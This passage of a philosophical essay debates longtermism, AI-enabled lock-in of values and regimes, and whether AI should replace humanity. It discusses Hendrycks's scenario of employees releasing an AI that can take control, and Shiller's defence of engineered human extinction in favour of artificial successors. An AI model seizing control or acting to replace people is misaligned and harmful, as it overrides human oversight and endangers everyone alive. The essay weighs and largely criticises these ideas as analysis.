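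3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check whether the working systems have drifted from their goals.

The last step would be like bringing back the framers of the American constitution whenever judges disagreed about it. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could inspect the other's AI systems.

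A dictator might also avoid death through medical advances or by training an AI to imitate them closely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers could also choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of human children. The population might then love the regime, which would hardly need to watch them.

A regime doesn't need to have all of this ready at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were secure for ten years could use the time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If each period were twice as long as the last, fifteen successful periods would cover more than 300,000 years. With a 95% chance of success each time, the regime would have a 46% chance of lasting that long. If every period lasted only ten years, it would need 30,000 successes in a row, and at the same odds its chance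 would be practically zero. The argument therefore works only if control becomes much more durable over time.

One objection is that no political arrangement has lasted anywhere near 300,000 years. That is more than 1,200 times the age of the American constitution. MacAskill answers that the past may be a poor guide, because rulers' deaths, new generations, inventions and foreign rivals caused much of the change, and advanced AI could remove all of these causes. But new causes could still appear. An AI that perfectly preserved the intentions of people in 2040 would still have to apply them to situations those people never imagined.

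The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last forever in principle, but programmers keep changing it and it tends to decay. For lock-in, an immortal power would also need stable values and control of the world, and Hanson doubts that a single AI system or its owner would get far enough ahead to take control.

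Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he said lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill suggested keeping any country from becoming too populous and giving humanity centuries to reflect before making irreversible choices. A central authority strong enough to enforce these limits might become permanent. This is a serious objection to proposals for a world government, but not to measures that disperse power, such as preventing one company's executives from secretly controlling its AI.

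### Whether only extinction matters to people alive today

*X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* sharply distinguishes extinction from other existential catastrophes. Anyone can oppose extinction in the coming decades because it would kill eight billion people. But lock-in and permanent stagnation are existential catastrophes because of the long future they would spoil, so on this argument people need a long view to prioritize them.

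A dictatorship is a good test of the argument because it also harms the living. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people in two years in a single country. If a world dictatorship halved the value of the rest of everyone's life, that would be as bad for people now alive as about 4.1 billion deaths. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save the equivalent of 4.1 million lives in expectation, half as many as the same cut in the risk of extinction. Someone who cares only about present people would therefore have a strong reason to prevent it.

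People who consider only their own lifetimes would have little reason to care how long a dictatorship lasted after they died. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so a 50-year dictatorship would be nearly as bad for them as one lasting 300,000 years. On a long horizon, the longer dictatorship would be 6,000 times worse. A short view therefore supports resisting a coup but gives no special priority to preventing irreversible ones. This difference would shrink if medicine let people alive today live for many centuries, because they would spend those centuries under the regime.

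The argument is stronger for comfortable disempowerment. MacAskill expects people in most such futures to feel "pretty fine" about their situation. If AI also cured diseases and ended poverty, many people alive today might prefer its rule to their present government. They might object to losing their freedom, but someone concerned with the next 300,000 years would also object that nobody born later could choose differently.

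A long view is even more important for futures that are good but far worse than they could have been. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* gives an example, close to MacAskill's own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future but, if it does, achieves only 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the 20% risk of a nearly worthless future would gain 2% of that value (20% × 10%). Making every other future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

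The result depends heavily on the assumption that surviving futures would achieve only 10% of the best feasible value. If they would achieve 90%, removing the danger would gain 18 percentage points, and perfecting the surviving futures would gain only 8. The two gains would be equal if surviving futures achieved 80%. Nobody can measure this percentage, because nobody can describe the best feasible future. The comparison also considers only the size of the two problems. MacAskill accepts that improving the surviving futures is probably harder than removing the danger, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view.

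### Whether the long view makes human extinction acceptable

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Hendrycks accuses some longtermists of putting humanity at risk for the sake of AI. He is criticising total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of well-being and give no priority to any species. If AI systems are conscious and can produce more happiness than humans from the same amount of energy, total utilitarianism implies that they should get the resources. If enough AI systems could exist, it could imply that they should replace humanity.

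Some philosophers have defended this conclusion. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller starts from the premise that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if they lose comparatively little by doing so. He argues that people should therefore engineer their own extinction, so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Many people would deny that the end of their species is a comparatively small loss. The premise also doesn't support an AI killing people, since their loss would then be enormous.

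Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise more accommodating to humans, in which AI systems capable of great happiness get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium. But based on MacAskill's estimate of current resource use, 0.01% of the solar system's resources would be about a billion times what humanity uses now. Total utilitarians would give up very little by leaving humans that much, and would have good reason to do so in case they are wrong about AI consciousness.

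Hendrycks has a stronger point about risk. Suppose humans would contribute 0.01% of the future's total value and AI systems the rest. A strict total utilitarian would then accept guaranteed human extinction in return for anything more than a 0.01-percentage-point increase in the chance of a future with happy AI systems. Hendrycks worries that the public could vote to keep humans in charge, and that employees who think this too harmful to future AI systems could then release an AI that can take control.

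It is unclear how many people in the industry would do this. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, based on personal impressions, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Many others in the field have connections to effective altruism, but that doesn't show they would sacrifice humanity. Hendrycks himself says that possibly none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction. He suggests that the government block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. This would let officials decide which moral beliefs the builders of AI may act on, a power that anyone worried about lock-in should consider dangerous.

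Longtermists can answer that they needn't be strict total utilitarians. MacAskill says his argument for better futures doesn't require maximising the good whatever the means, and he accepts special duties to people alive now. Someone can also care about the next 300,000 years because they value humanity itself, as Frick does. They would then reject replacing humanity, however happy its successors were. Even strict total utilitarians have reason to fear a misaligned AI, since it would pursue goals that might have nothing to do with anyone's well-being.

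The philosopher Émile Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, argues in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that the aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" are broadly pro-extinctionist. Torres reads the term "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in 2002, as covering anything that would prevent a vast civilisation of digital posthumans. On that reading, never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, but the disappearance of biological humans might not be.

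Torres is right that some definitions of existential risk allow humanity to disappear if suitable successors replace it. But those definitions don't imply that humanity should be replaced, and many people work on AI safety because they don't want AI to kill them or their families. Warnings like Coxon's and Hubinger's in the autumn of 2026 were about human beings dying.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres distinguishes people who want newly built AI systems to replace humanity from people who want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Some of the second group want ordinary humans to survive alongside them. Torres thinks this would fail because posthumans would see ordinary humans as useless consumers of valuable resources. MacAskill's point that humans need few resources is a partial answer, but it relies on the goodwill of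 posthumans whom humans could no longer control.

Over 300,000 years, people may change a great deal even without such technology. Someone who cares about humanity's continuation could accept that and still object to a change forced on people. On this view, consent matters more than Torres's distinction. A family that chooses over many generations to live digitally has decided its own future, but people killed by an AI have not, even if the AI flourishes.
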